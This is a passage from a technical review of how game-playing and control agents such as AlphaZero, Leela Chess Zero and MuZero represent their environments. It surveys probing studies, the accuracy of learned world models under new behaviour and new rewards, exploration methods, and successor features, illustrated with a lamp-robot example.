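Researchers can also look inside a trained network for knowledge beyond what winning requires. Most of this work studies AlphaZero and its relatives, with only a little on MuZero. AlphaZero gets the rules from its simulator, so its network encodes positions but has no component that predicts the next position. The network may still represent information about future moves, because that helps it predict which move the search will choose.

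### What a probe can and can't show

To find out what a network encodes, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a property of a position, such as whether the king is in check, from the network's internal activations. They train it on activations from thousands of labeled positions and test it on new ones.

A probe can score highly on a property that the network never learned to encode and the agent doesn't use. In the lamp world, for example, a probe could probably recover the lamp's colour even from an encoder with random weights, though none of the robot's actions depends on the colour.

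The probe may also compute the property it is testing for. Suppose the latent state holds two numbers, one for position and one for colour, each 0 or 1, and we probe for whether they match. A linear probe, which adds up weighted activations and compares the total with a threshold, gets at most three of the four states right. A probe with an extra layer gets all four, because it computes the match itself. In chess, the board determines whether a king is in check, so a powerful enough probe could work this out from the raw input. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that a network can't add information to its input but can make the information easier to extract.

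Researchers therefore keep their probes simple and compare them with controls, such as the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network. But simple probes miss some information, so a low score doesn't prove that the network lacks it. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change the activations that carry it and see whether the output changes.

### Human chess concepts, and some new ones

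The 2021 report is a longer version of a study by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. They took concepts such as king safety and threats from the formula that the chess program Stockfish 8 uses to score positions, and added 116 of their own, including whether a player has both bishops. They used positions from 100,000 human games. For each concept, they trained a separate linear probe on each of the network's 20 layers, at many points during a million training steps.

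For many concepts, the probes did badly on the raw input and on the untrained network, but improved rapidly after about 32,000 training steps. From 64,000 steps on, probes on the later layers explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score. Probes also detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, and were more accurate in later layers. So the network represents some consequences of moves not yet played.

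Although AlphaZero learned without human games, a probe can approximate Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's internal states. The probe could do this well just by decoding AlphaZero's own estimate of who is winning, because Stockfish's score estimates the same thing. The probe's largest errors suggest that it partly did. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because its search handles them separately, but AlphaZero's network has to account for them to predict the result.

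Some concepts became harder to decode in later layers. For example, a probe could recover Stockfish's measure of material imbalance from the trained network's early layers but not from the last one. McGrath and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from six Stockfish concepts, and the weight on imbalance ended up near zero. The early layers may compute imbalance as a step towards something else, or it may be a by-product.

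Probes predicted a few concepts very poorly from every layer. Many of these concepts involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on the same colour squares as a bishop. This is weak evidence that the network discards these concepts, because training penalised the probes for using many activations, and information about pawns is spread over many squares.

McGrath and colleagues could only find concepts they had thought to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from AlphaZero's search instead. They compared the line of play the search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction in the activations that used as few neurons as possible and gave the chosen line a higher score at every step. They kept a direction only if examples of it helped another network learn to play similar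 positions, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

Four leading grandmasters then looked at examples. In one position, most players would capture with a rook to attack the black king, but AlphaZero retreats its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters agreed with it more often than before. The study had only four participants and compared them with their own earlier results, so it is hard to say how much they learned. The method is also unsuitable for finding knowledge beyond what winning requires, because it selects whatever distinguishes good play from bad.

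### Hex patterns and wasted moves

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero agent that plays on a 9-by-9 board. They probed it for nine patterns that Hex players learn. One is the bridge, in which two pieces have two possible links between them, so the opponent can't block both.

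Control probes were trained on boards with their cells rearranged, in the same way on every board. This preserves all the information but destroys the shapes that matter in Hex. Each pattern also had 100 test boards. On the boards for patterns that help to connect pieces, the agent loses unless it responds correctly.

The agent used all of those patterns by the end of training, and its play began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. The agent with search also improved before its policy network alone did. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search discovers a pattern by trying moves, and the network comes to represent it by learning to imitate the search. Their explanation fits the order of these improvements, but they didn't test whether the agent uses the activations they probed.

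The network also learned the geometry of the board. Its first layer receives the cells as a list that doesn't indicate which ones touch. About three quarters of the way through training, the cells it encoded most similarly were nearly always neighbours. It had trained only on search results and game results, but a player trying not to connect its sides would need the same geometry.

Recognising dead cells is closer to something winning doesn't require, because a dead cell can't affect the result, whoever fills it. The probes did worse on dead cells, and on a related pattern, than on most other patterns. At the end of training, the agent still made pointless moves of this kind in about a quarter of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that it has no reason to avoid a wasted move that doesn't change the result. But dead cells are hard to recognise in general, so the network might encode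 them poorly even if they mattered more.

### Looking ahead in Leela

The best evidence that a network uses what it represents comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program similar to AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela's policy network without any search. The network is a transformer with a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information square by square. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't. Each puzzle has one winning line, which begins with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

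Jenner and colleagues changed each board slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They ran the network on the altered board and copied its activations at one square into the run on the original board. If the network then gives the original board's best move a lower probability, it needed the information at that square.

Replacing the network's internal state in one late layer at the square where a piece would land on the third move lowered a typical probability for the right first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's landing square, the same change at the most sensitive other square in each puzzle would on average lower it only to about 37%. A probe identified the third move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

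They also found parts of the network that pass information between squares along the paths of knights, bishops or rooks. Blocking the information passed this way from the square where the third move lands made the network much less likely to choose the right move in most puzzles. These parts encode how pieces move, which a player trying to lose would also need to know. However, the designers supplied some of this knowledge, because the input specifies which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move.

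*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves and found that the network considers alternative lines. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) likewise found signs that the transformer considers possibilities in parallel. Cruz's probes could also decode the opponent's replies, but replacing activations at the squares where the opponent's pieces would land had no significant direct effect. The network may use that information indirectly, or not at all.

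Information can affect a network's output without deciding it, so a network that fails to play a move may still encode the information needed to find it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favours the right move but the final output favours another. The look-ahead works much as usual in these puzzles, and in 97% of them the network's value estimate is higher after the right move than after the one it chooses. When they altered the activations in a late layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

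### MuZero's imagined states

MuZero also has to learn the dynamics, so its predicted states are a better place to look for a world model. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) trained small versions of MuZero on simple control tasks. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. The car's state is its position and velocity, which MuZero encoded in four or eight numbers.

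They encoded every combination of position and velocity and plotted the results. The original two-dimensional space was largely recognisable, though bent and stretched so that states with similar values were close together. The time the car needs to get out depends on both its position and its velocity, so a model needs to keep both to predict values well.

Next they traced the latent states of a successful run in two ways. One was to encode every real observation, and the other was to encode only the first and let the dynamics function predict the later states. The two sequences diverged, with the predicted states occupying a different region of the latent space. This happened repeatedly, so a probe or decoder trained on encoded states may well fail on predicted ones.

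The predicted states were still useful. When de Vries and colleagues let the agents see the real state only once every ten steps, all of them solved the task, although they were trained to predict only three steps ahead. One agent with an added self-prediction loss solved it with an observation only every 200 steps. These tests used one run of each version.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* reconstructs observations from MuZero's latent states in 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), and the Atari games *Breakout*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Pong*. In the board games, the reconstructed boards were accurate after a few imagined steps but blurred by step 20. In the Atari games, errors grew faster, especially for small moving objects.

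In *Breakout*, the decoder couldn't draw the ball even from an encoding of the current screen. The agent still scored 359 points, close to the 383 of a version trained without a decoder, which would be hard to do without tracking the ball. The latent state probably represented the ball in a form the decoder hadn't learned to draw, because the ball covers so few pixels.

The images the decoder did produce are also hard to interpret. Its error was part of the training loss, which pushed the latent states to retain the picture, so the images don't show what MuZero would retain without that pressure. For the Atari games, training also included a self-prediction loss. Playing strength changed little overall, so models that play about equally well can be under very different pressure to retain the picture. In the Procgen experiments, where the decoder didn't influence the agent, plain MuZero's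 predicted states were much less informative.

MuZero can still play well despite the growing errors, partly because its search averages many value estimates. If one imagined state is rated 0.3 too high and the next 0.2 too low, their average is only 0.05 too high. In Go, averaging values over 15 imagined steps, about the depth of a search with 400 simulations, gave much smaller errors than using one predicted value. In Gomoku, values also stayed accurate for about ten imagined steps past the end of the game, so they still reflected who had won when the search continued past a win. MuZero also starts each search from a new observation, so errors don't carry over from one real move to the next.

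Averaging doesn't cancel errors that are all in the same direction. With thousands of simulations per move, performance kept improving in Go and Gomoku and stayed the same in *Pong*, but fell in *Breakout* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, possibly because deeper searches accumulated errors.

Recent work on other models also finds that accurate representations and good performance don't always occur together. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) found that three models could earn high rewards without faithful latent dynamics, especially when they learned from pixels. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), the model of that name matched or outperformed a competing model on every probe in a two-room navigation task, but planned worse. By contrast, *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) found that two models trained to predict observations in *Breakout* and *Pong* represented the game state in an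 almost linear form, and interventions confirmed that they used these representations. Their training requires them to encode the game state, so this result doesn't show what MuZero would learn without that requirement.

### Needed, correlated or left over

Most of what these studies found is needed to win. Leela needs its look-ahead in difficult positions, since disrupting it makes the right move less likely. The Hex agent needs something like the Hex patterns to pass the tests built around them, though not necessarily in the form that the probes read. In MountainCar, the agent needs the car's position and velocity because the value depends on both.

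McGrath and colleagues' probes may be able to predict Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's activations only because the score correlates with winning. The probes can't rule this out, however accurate they are. Researchers could test it by altering the activations that the probe reads while leaving AlphaZero's value estimate unchanged, and seeing whether its moves change. It is similarly unclear why the opponent's replies can be read from Leela's activations.

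There is little evidence that the networks encode knowledge that is neither needed for winning nor correlated with something that is. McGrath and colleagues found an arbitrary preference in the opening. After the same five opening moves, two training runs gave about 90% probability to a knight move, and two others gave nearly as much to a pawn move that many experts consider equally good. This difference in policy doesn't show that any of the networks encoded more about chess than it needed.

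In the 2021 report, probes could read simple piece counts from every layer at every stage of training, including before it began. So a network can pass on details of its input without having learned to, and training may never remove them. But piece counts matter in chess, as does almost everything else on the board, so board games are a poor place to look for information that winning doesn't require. Atari games are better because their screens include details, such as the score, that usually have no effect on what happens next. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* decoded the score from the model's internal states until it blurred in later imagined steps, but the decoder's loss had trained the model to retain it.

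A cleaner test would put something like the lamp on the screen and train MuZero with its original loss. Researchers would then freeze the network and probe for the colour, using an untrained network as a control. If they could read the colour from encoded observations but not from the state predicted after a press, even with a probe trained on predicted states, the encoder would have kept a detail whose dynamics the model never learned. If they could also read the new colour from the predicted state, but not from the untrained network's, MuZero would have learned something about the world that it didn't need in order to earn reward.

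## How well does a task-shaped model serve behaviour and rewards it was not trained on?

A model that suits its training task can fail if the agent starts to behave differently while pursuing the same reward, or if the designers give it a new reward in the same environment. An agent that plans can't avoid changes in behaviour, because planning means predicting the results of actions it doesn't usually take.

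### New behaviour under the same reward

He and colleagues measured how well MuZero's model predicts the results of unfamiliar behaviour. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play *Breakout*, and saved copies of each at many points in training. The environments are deterministic, so the starting state and a sequence of $h$ actions determine the rewards that follow. The model's error for the sequence is

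$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\hat r_{t+k}\Big|$$

where $r$ stands for the real rewards and $\hat r$ for the model's predictions. To get the error for a policy, they averaged the difference over the action sequences that the policy would produce, and then took the absolute value.

They first tested the model on the policy the agent was using to collect its data, where the model should be most accurate. The error was close to zero for very short sequences but grew steadily with length, up to the number of steps used in training (five in *Breakout*, ten in the others). So the model wasn't exactly value equivalent even for the agent's own policy.

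Next they tested the model on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four actions in the other two environments. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. This pattern seemed to get stronger with training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became more predictable.

Many of those sequences are things no sensible agent would do, so errors about them may not matter much. The model's accuracy about policies better than the current one matters more. He and colleagues therefore used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Every model was most accurate about the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later, better policies. Such errors can limit planning, because a planner can't find a better policy if its model doesn't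 rate that policy as better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ.

The frozen-lamp model would pass all these tests. A given sequence of actions takes the lamp robot to the same positions whatever the lamp does, so the model predicts the rewards correctly. This holds even for a policy that reacts to the lamp, because the tests generate the policy's actions in the real environment. MuZero's errors are in predicting reward, which its loss does penalise, after actions that were rare in the data. The loss also lets the model leave out irrelevant details, but the frozen-lamp model shows that such omissions can't therefore explain these errors.

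### How the policy prior protects the search

To find out how much these errors limit planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network in MuZero's tree search with random play. They estimated the value at the end of each path by playing random actions inside the model, which made the result depend more heavily on the model. They compared the learned model with the real simulator, and the trained policy prior with a uniform one.

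With the uniform prior, searching with the learned model helped somewhat in Cart Pole, though much less than searching with the simulator, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and *Breakout*. With the trained prior, enough search improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was small compared with the gain from searching with the simulator. In *Breakout*, search with the learned model never beat the trained prior.

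With an accurate model, a good prior mainly saves time, since a long enough search would find the good actions anyway. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the trained prior helped more with the learned model than with the simulator, and running more simulations didn't quickly close the gap. This is probably because the prior favours actions the agent often takes, which are also the ones the model predicts well. In support of this explanation, a check in Cart Pole found that the trained prior kept the search closer to the agent's usual behaviour and that the model's errors along the simulated paths were smaller. Keeping the search away from unusual actions protects it from the model's errors about them, but can also make it miss good actions that the model predicts correctly.

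The complete failures probably overstate the problem. In Lunar Lander, the random-play test ran the model for up to 128 steps, although training had never covered more than ten. MuZero normally stops much sooner and relies on its value network. The comparison across points in training doesn't have this weakness, so it is better evidence that the model is unreliable for new behaviour.

The value network has a similar problem. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search that ignores the prior and picks the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed even when the search used the real simulator, so the errors must have been in the value estimates. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with five actions, five steps of this search evaluate each action once. Picking the best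 of the five did much worse than following the prior with no search.

### Why MuZero succeeds anyway

MuZero can learn to play very well with a model that is reliable only near its current behaviour. Hamrick and colleagues found where search helps by switching it off in different parts of the process. The scores below are medians over eight tasks, including Go on a small board, two Atari games and three control tasks, scaled so that an untrained network scores 0% and the full MuZero 100%.

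| What the agent uses deep search for | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it looks one step ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Search helps mostly during training, when it only has to find small improvements on what the agent already does. The agent then tries these improvements, and the new data correct the model around the new behaviour. An agent that can't collect new data, or whose behaviour has to change all at once, doesn't get these corrections, and more search doesn't make up for them. In the final test, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower with 625 simulations per move than with the usual number.

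Hamrick and colleagues also added a reconstruction loss in five of the tasks. Final scores barely changed, though the agent started improving sooner in four of them. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum, the version that used search only for training targets earned no reward without the reconstruction loss but some with it. So reconstruction made the model somewhat more accurate without changing the overall pattern. In a separate study, He and colleagues suggest that such losses may help a model generalise when data are scarce, but they tested only MuZero's loss.

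### Paying the robot for a blue lamp

Now suppose the lamp robot's designers stop paying it for being at the door, and instead pay it 1 for each step it begins with the lamp blue. If the lamp is red, the robot should press once. From then on it should keep moving back and forth, because moving leaves the colour alone. The table gives the value of each action, followed by the best possible behaviour, in reality and in the frozen-lamp model:

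| Lamp | Action | Real value | Value in the frozen-lamp model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Press | 9 | 0 |
| Red | Move | 8.1 | 0 |
| Blue | Press | 9.1 | 10 |
| Blue | Move | 10 | 10 |

Under the old reward, the model led to the best possible plan. Under the new one, it values a red state at 0 when the true value is 9, because nothing in the model turns the lamp blue. It also gives both actions the same value in every state, so the robot can't use it to choose between them. If the robot breaks ties by moving, it never turns a red lamp blue and earns nothing. If it tosses a coin, it earns 4.5 on average from red and 5.5 from blue.

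This failure comes from the loss. Even if the robot had pressed the button a thousand times in every state, a loss that covers only the old reward and its values would still not penalize a model in which the lamp never changes.

Data can cause a very similar failure. Suppose the loss requires the model to predict the lamp, but the data come only from the old best plan, pressing at the door and moving at the bench. A model can then fit the data perfectly while ignoring the action, by predicting that the lamp changes colour at the door and keeps its colour at the bench. Under the new reward, this model values the door at 5.26 when the lamp is blue and 4.74 when it is red, instead of 10 and 9. It too gives both actions the same value, so someone watching the robot might be unable to tell whether the loss or the data caused the failure.

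A robot can fail in a third way, by not finding out that the reward has changed. Even with a perfect model, it will then keep standing at the door.

### New tasks for a robot arm

Anand and colleagues tested MuZero on new rewards in Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing an object or picking it up. In ML-10, the agent trains on ten tasks and is tested on five others. In ML-45, it trains on 45. The agents learned from camera images over 50 million frames. The "new tasks" columns below give the success rate without further training, and the "fine-tuned" columns give the rate after another 10 million steps on the new tasks.

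| Agent | ML-10: training | ML-10: new tasks | ML-10: fine-tuned | ML-45: training | ML-45: new tasks | ML-45: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (model-free) | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |

MuZero did better than the model-free agent on new tasks but still failed at most of them. Reconstruction, which had helped with new levels in Procgen, made almost no difference before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, pre-trained agents learned faster than agents starting from scratch, so some of what they had learned transferred. Reconstruction didn't speed up fine-tuning, though final success rates were slightly higher with it.

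Anand and colleagues offer several explanations. The data came from agents pursuing the training tasks, so it may not cover what the new tasks need. The gradients came largely from the training tasks' rewards, so the model may over-represent what matters for those tasks. The agent also has to discover the new reward, which may be the main bottleneck even with a good model. The agent also gets only 15 frames of history, which may be too few to identify the task.

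The experiment can't separate these explanations. Adding reconstruction makes the model depend less on the old rewards, but the agent still has the same narrow data and still doesn't know the new reward. The result therefore shows that a richer loss isn't sufficient, but the original loss may still have done harm. The success rates before fine-tuning are especially weak evidence about the model, because the agent didn't have the new reward function and couldn't have planned for it even with a perfect model of the arm. The new tasks also involve unfamiliar objects, so the reward wasn't the only thing that changed.

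Some evidence supports the idea that discovering the reward is the bottleneck. Two methods that train agents to adapt quickly reached success rates of 32% to 40% after a few attempts at the new tasks. Anand and colleagues suggest that these agents may have learned to explore better, though the agents had also trained for about eight times as long, and on exact positions instead of images. *World Action Planner* (2026) reaches a related conclusion in theory. It finds that agents that share one model across many tasks have an advantage over agents that imitate demonstrations of each task if the planner can score any task's reward when it plans, but not if the agent must estimate each task's reward separately from samples.

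### Exploring before the reward is known

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, removed the problem of discovering the reward by simply telling the agent what it was. Their agent, Plan2Explore, first explores without any task. It has the same kind of world model as Dreamer, plus five small networks that each predict features of the next image. Its reward for exploring is how much the five disagree:

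$$D(s,a)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(\mu_k(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\big)^2$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $\bar\mu$ is the average. If the agent has never tried an action, the five networks might predict 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3 for some feature, which gives a reward of 0.085. After many tries their predictions agree and the reward drops towards zero. This happens even if the outcome is random, because all five converge to the average outcome. The agent uses its world model to plan routes to places where it expects disagreement, instead of finding them by chance.

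After exploring, the Plan2Explore agent receives a reward function and uses it to label its stored data. It then learns to predict the reward from its latent states and trains a policy entirely in imagination. On 20 control tasks, its performance came close to that of a Dreamer agent that had received the task's reward throughout training.

In the most informative experiment, Sekar and colleagues trained a Dreamer agent to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then used its data and model to train policies for running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. Dreamer did well at running forward but about as badly as random exploration on the other three tasks. Plan2Explore did well on all four. Both agents reconstructed images and received the new reward functions, so neither the lack of a reconstruction loss nor an unknown reward can explain Dreamer's failure. The main difference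 was the data, since an agent rewarded for running forward has little reason to learn how to run backward.

Exploration also helps MuZero. Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) followed up on the Meta-World results in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, using a version of MuZero with a self-prediction loss. In the first phase, they replaced the task's reward with a curiosity reward, which is high when the agent sees something unlike what it has seen before. In Crafter, a survival game, this phase lasted 150 million steps. The agent then had one million steps to learn from the game's real reward, which it had to discover for itself.

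Agents that used a model in both phases transferred better than those that were model-free in one or both. Resetting parts of the network before the second phase showed that both the policy and the dynamics model contributed to transfer. Having a model helped more when the environment stayed the same than when it contained new objects.

The curiosity reward changes the loss as well as the data, because MuZero's model now has to predict curiosity rewards. If a robot in the lamp world were rewarded for seeing new things, its first sight of a blue lamp would affect its reward and values. A model trained on reward can therefore be quite general if the reward depends on nearly everything the agent sees.

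### When exploration isn't enough

In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 exploration rewards. They tested some of these with each of three ways of training Dreamer's latent state: reconstructing the observation, predicting the encoding of the next observation, and matching the encoding of the current one. Task rewards influenced neither the model nor exploration. The researchers then trained policies for known tasks inside the finished models, with no further practice in the environment.

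In 25 control tasks where the agent observes its joints and movements directly, the best exploration methods matched agents trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a fast version of Crafter, the best combination reached only 51% of the performance of agents trained on the task. The agent must do things in order in Craftax, such as gathering materials before making a tool, so an exploring agent may never reach the situations that a later task depends on.

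Training the latent state by reconstruction generally worked best when agents learned from images, but one of the alternatives could do very well when agents observed their joints directly. Keller and colleagues caution that the three versions also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

A partly general model can still save a lot of practice. After 500,000 steps on the real Craftax task, the best pre-trained agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch, which needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. But training a policy for too long inside the frozen model before moving it to the real task made it worse at adapting. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model was accurate about familiar situations but not about those needed for further progress, so the policy became too specialised to the situations the model already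 covered. MuZero had a similar problem when it searched too far.

### The loss or the data?

Models that never learn from reward often cope poorly with new goals, so the loss can't be the whole problem. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained five such models on recordings of experts pursuing one goal, then used them to plan for another. In one task, the experts push a T-shaped block to a target, and when they are far from the block, they nearly always move towards it. The new goal is to avoid the block. This needs only ordinary movement in two dimensions, but the model trained on pushing does badly at it.

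Nam and colleagues made sure that each new goal involved only familiar positions and familiar actions, in unfamiliar combinations. They explain the failure with the formula for what a passive observer of the experts would see:

$$T^\pi(s'\mid s)=\int T(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,da$$

Here $T$ is the real dynamics and $\pi$ is the experts' policy. If the experts nearly always do the same thing in a state, a model can fit the data by predicting $T^\pi$ and ignoring the action, like the lamp model that predicts the colour will change at the door whatever the robot does. Three more models received the exact state of the environment instead of images, and their predictions and plans also got worse under new goals. So information lost by the encoder can't fully explain the failure.

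*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) isolates the effect of data even more directly by training the same model, with the same frozen image encoder, on two datasets for each of two robot tasks. Both datasets contained the same 200 expert demonstrations, plus 1,000 attempts by a learned policy. In one dataset the attempts came from an early version of the policy, which behaved more variedly, and in the other from the final version. The model trained on the more varied attempts predicted held-out data better at every horizon, although those attempts included failures. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) finds that data from agents pursuing a task are narrower than data from agents exploring, and that broader data are particularly useful to an agent that learns from a fixed dataset, since it can't correct its mistakes by trying things out.

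Data can be useful even if they don't come from deliberate exploration or from experts. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) compared six methods on 23 reward-free navigation datasets. Planning with a learned latent model generalised best and tolerated poor-quality data.

There is therefore strong evidence that narrow data cause failures on new behaviour and new rewards, but the evidence against the task-shaped loss is more indirect. The lamp example proves that a model trained with such a loss can leave out information a new reward needs, however good the data are. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) argue in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* that learned latent states are generally tied to the training task. Their model also reconstructs observations, and it predicts reward only from the explicit symbols in its latent state. It can adapt to new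 rewards without further experience if the same symbols can express them, but a symbol for the robot's position, for example, would not help with a reward for blue lamps.

The interference that Pu and colleagues tried to reduce suggests that different training tasks can also shape a shared model in conflicting ways. However, their main results cover only tasks used in training, so they don't show how such a network would handle a new reward.

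None of these experiments tests MuZero's original loss directly, which would mean training MuZero with that loss on broad data, giving it a new reward function, and comparing it with a model trained to predict observations from the same data. Plan2Explore and all three versions in Keller and colleagues' study tie the latent state to observations or their encodings, while Walker and colleagues added self-prediction and left MuZero to discover the new reward. It is still unknown how much worse a large agent would do on new rewards because of the original loss alone. The effect probably depends on how many features of its environment are, like the lamp, easy to see but irrelevant to every reward it has had so far.

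## Can knowledge of the environment and the reward be stored apart?

MuZero does not store its reward separately from its knowledge of the environment. The reward shapes its latent states, dynamics function and value estimates, so an engineer who wants to change the goal has to retrain all three. Successor features predict how much each feature in a list, such as being at the door, will occur under a given policy. The reward for each feature is stored separately, as a weight.

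### Value as a dot product

Suppose that a list of $d$ numbers, the features $\phi(s,a)$, describes each step, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot w$$

Two features are enough for the lamp robot. The first is 1 if the robot begins the step at the door and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if the lamp is blue when the step begins and 0 if it is red. The original reward has the weights $w=(1,0)$, and the reward for a blue lamp has $w=(0,1)$.

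Let $q_\pi(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum:

$$q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\phi(s_t,a_t)\cdot w\right]=\psi_\pi(s,a)\cdot w,\qquad \psi_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\phi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The vector $\psi_\pi$ holds the successor features, which depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on the weights.

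Suppose the robot starts at the door with a blue lamp. If it presses forever, it stays at the door, which gives $1/(1-0.9)=10$ for the first feature. The lamp is blue at every other step, which gives $1/(1-0.81)=5.26$ for the second. If it moves forever, the lamp stays blue and the robot is at the door only half the time.

| Policy | Successor features | Value if paid for the door | Value if paid for a blue lamp |
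|---|---|---|---|
| Press forever | (10, 5.26) | 10 | 5.26 |
| Move forever | (5.26, 10) | 5.26 | 10 |

If the designers swap the weights, the robot prefers the other policy without further learning. It can also evaluate mixed goals. If the designers set the reward at 1 for the door and 0.5 for a blue lamp, pressing is worth 12.63 and moving 10.26.

The idea goes back to Peter Dayan, who in 1993 proposed describing a state by the discounted number of visits an agent will make to every state under a fixed policy. For the robot that presses forever, this successor representation has 5.26 visits to "door, blue", 4.74 to "door, red" and none to the other two states. It needs a number for every state, which is impractical for a robot with a camera. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with features, which neural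 networks can handle. Like Dayan, they noted that the sums obey a Bellman equation with the features in place of the reward:

$$\psi_\pi(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\left[\psi_\pi(s',a')\right]$$

Any method for learning values can therefore learn successor features. The lamp robot in effect learns two value functions for the same policy, one for each feature. Finding the weights is a separate, much easier problem because the agent only has to fit a weighted sum of features to the rewards it observes.

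### Getting a new policy from old ones

Choosing the better of two old policies doesn't always give good behaviour. Under the original reward, a robot at the bench earns nothing by pressing forever and 4.74 by moving forever, but the best plan earns 9. Barreto and colleagues therefore let the agent switch between policies. In each state, it evaluates every action followed by every stored policy, and takes the action with the highest value:

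$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\,\max_i\,q_{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

They call this rule generalised policy improvement. At the bench, moving once and then pressing forever is worth 9, and no other combination is worth more than 4.74, so the robot moves. At the door, it presses. It therefore follows the best plan, although neither of its stored policies was that plan. With the weights $(0,1)$, the same rule makes it press once if the lamp is red and then keep moving, which is again the best plan.

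If each stored value is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the new policy satisfies

$$q_\pi(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_i\,q_{\pi_i}(s,a)-\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the real value of the new policy. The maximum on the right is the value of whichever old policy is best from that point. The last term is the most that the errors can lower the new policy's value below that maximum. It has a factor of 2 because the agent may overrate one action by $\epsilon$ while underrating another by the same amount, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ adds up the loss from repeating such mistakes. With a discount of 0.9 and errors of 0.1, the new policy can fall short of the best old one by at most 2.

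This compares the new policy only with the old ones, which may all be bad at the new task. Barreto and colleagues also bound the distance from the optimum. If the stored policies are optimal for the weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the loss on a task with weights $w$ is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+\epsilon\Big)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector and the minimum is the distance to the most similar task already solved. Suppose the lamp robot has solved only $(1,0)$, and its values are exact. If the new weights are $(1,0.1)$, it loses at most 2.8, when the best possible value is about 10.5. For $(0,1)$, the limit is 40, which is more than any policy could earn, so the theorem promises nothing. The rule still finds the best plan in that case, but only because the lamp world is so small.

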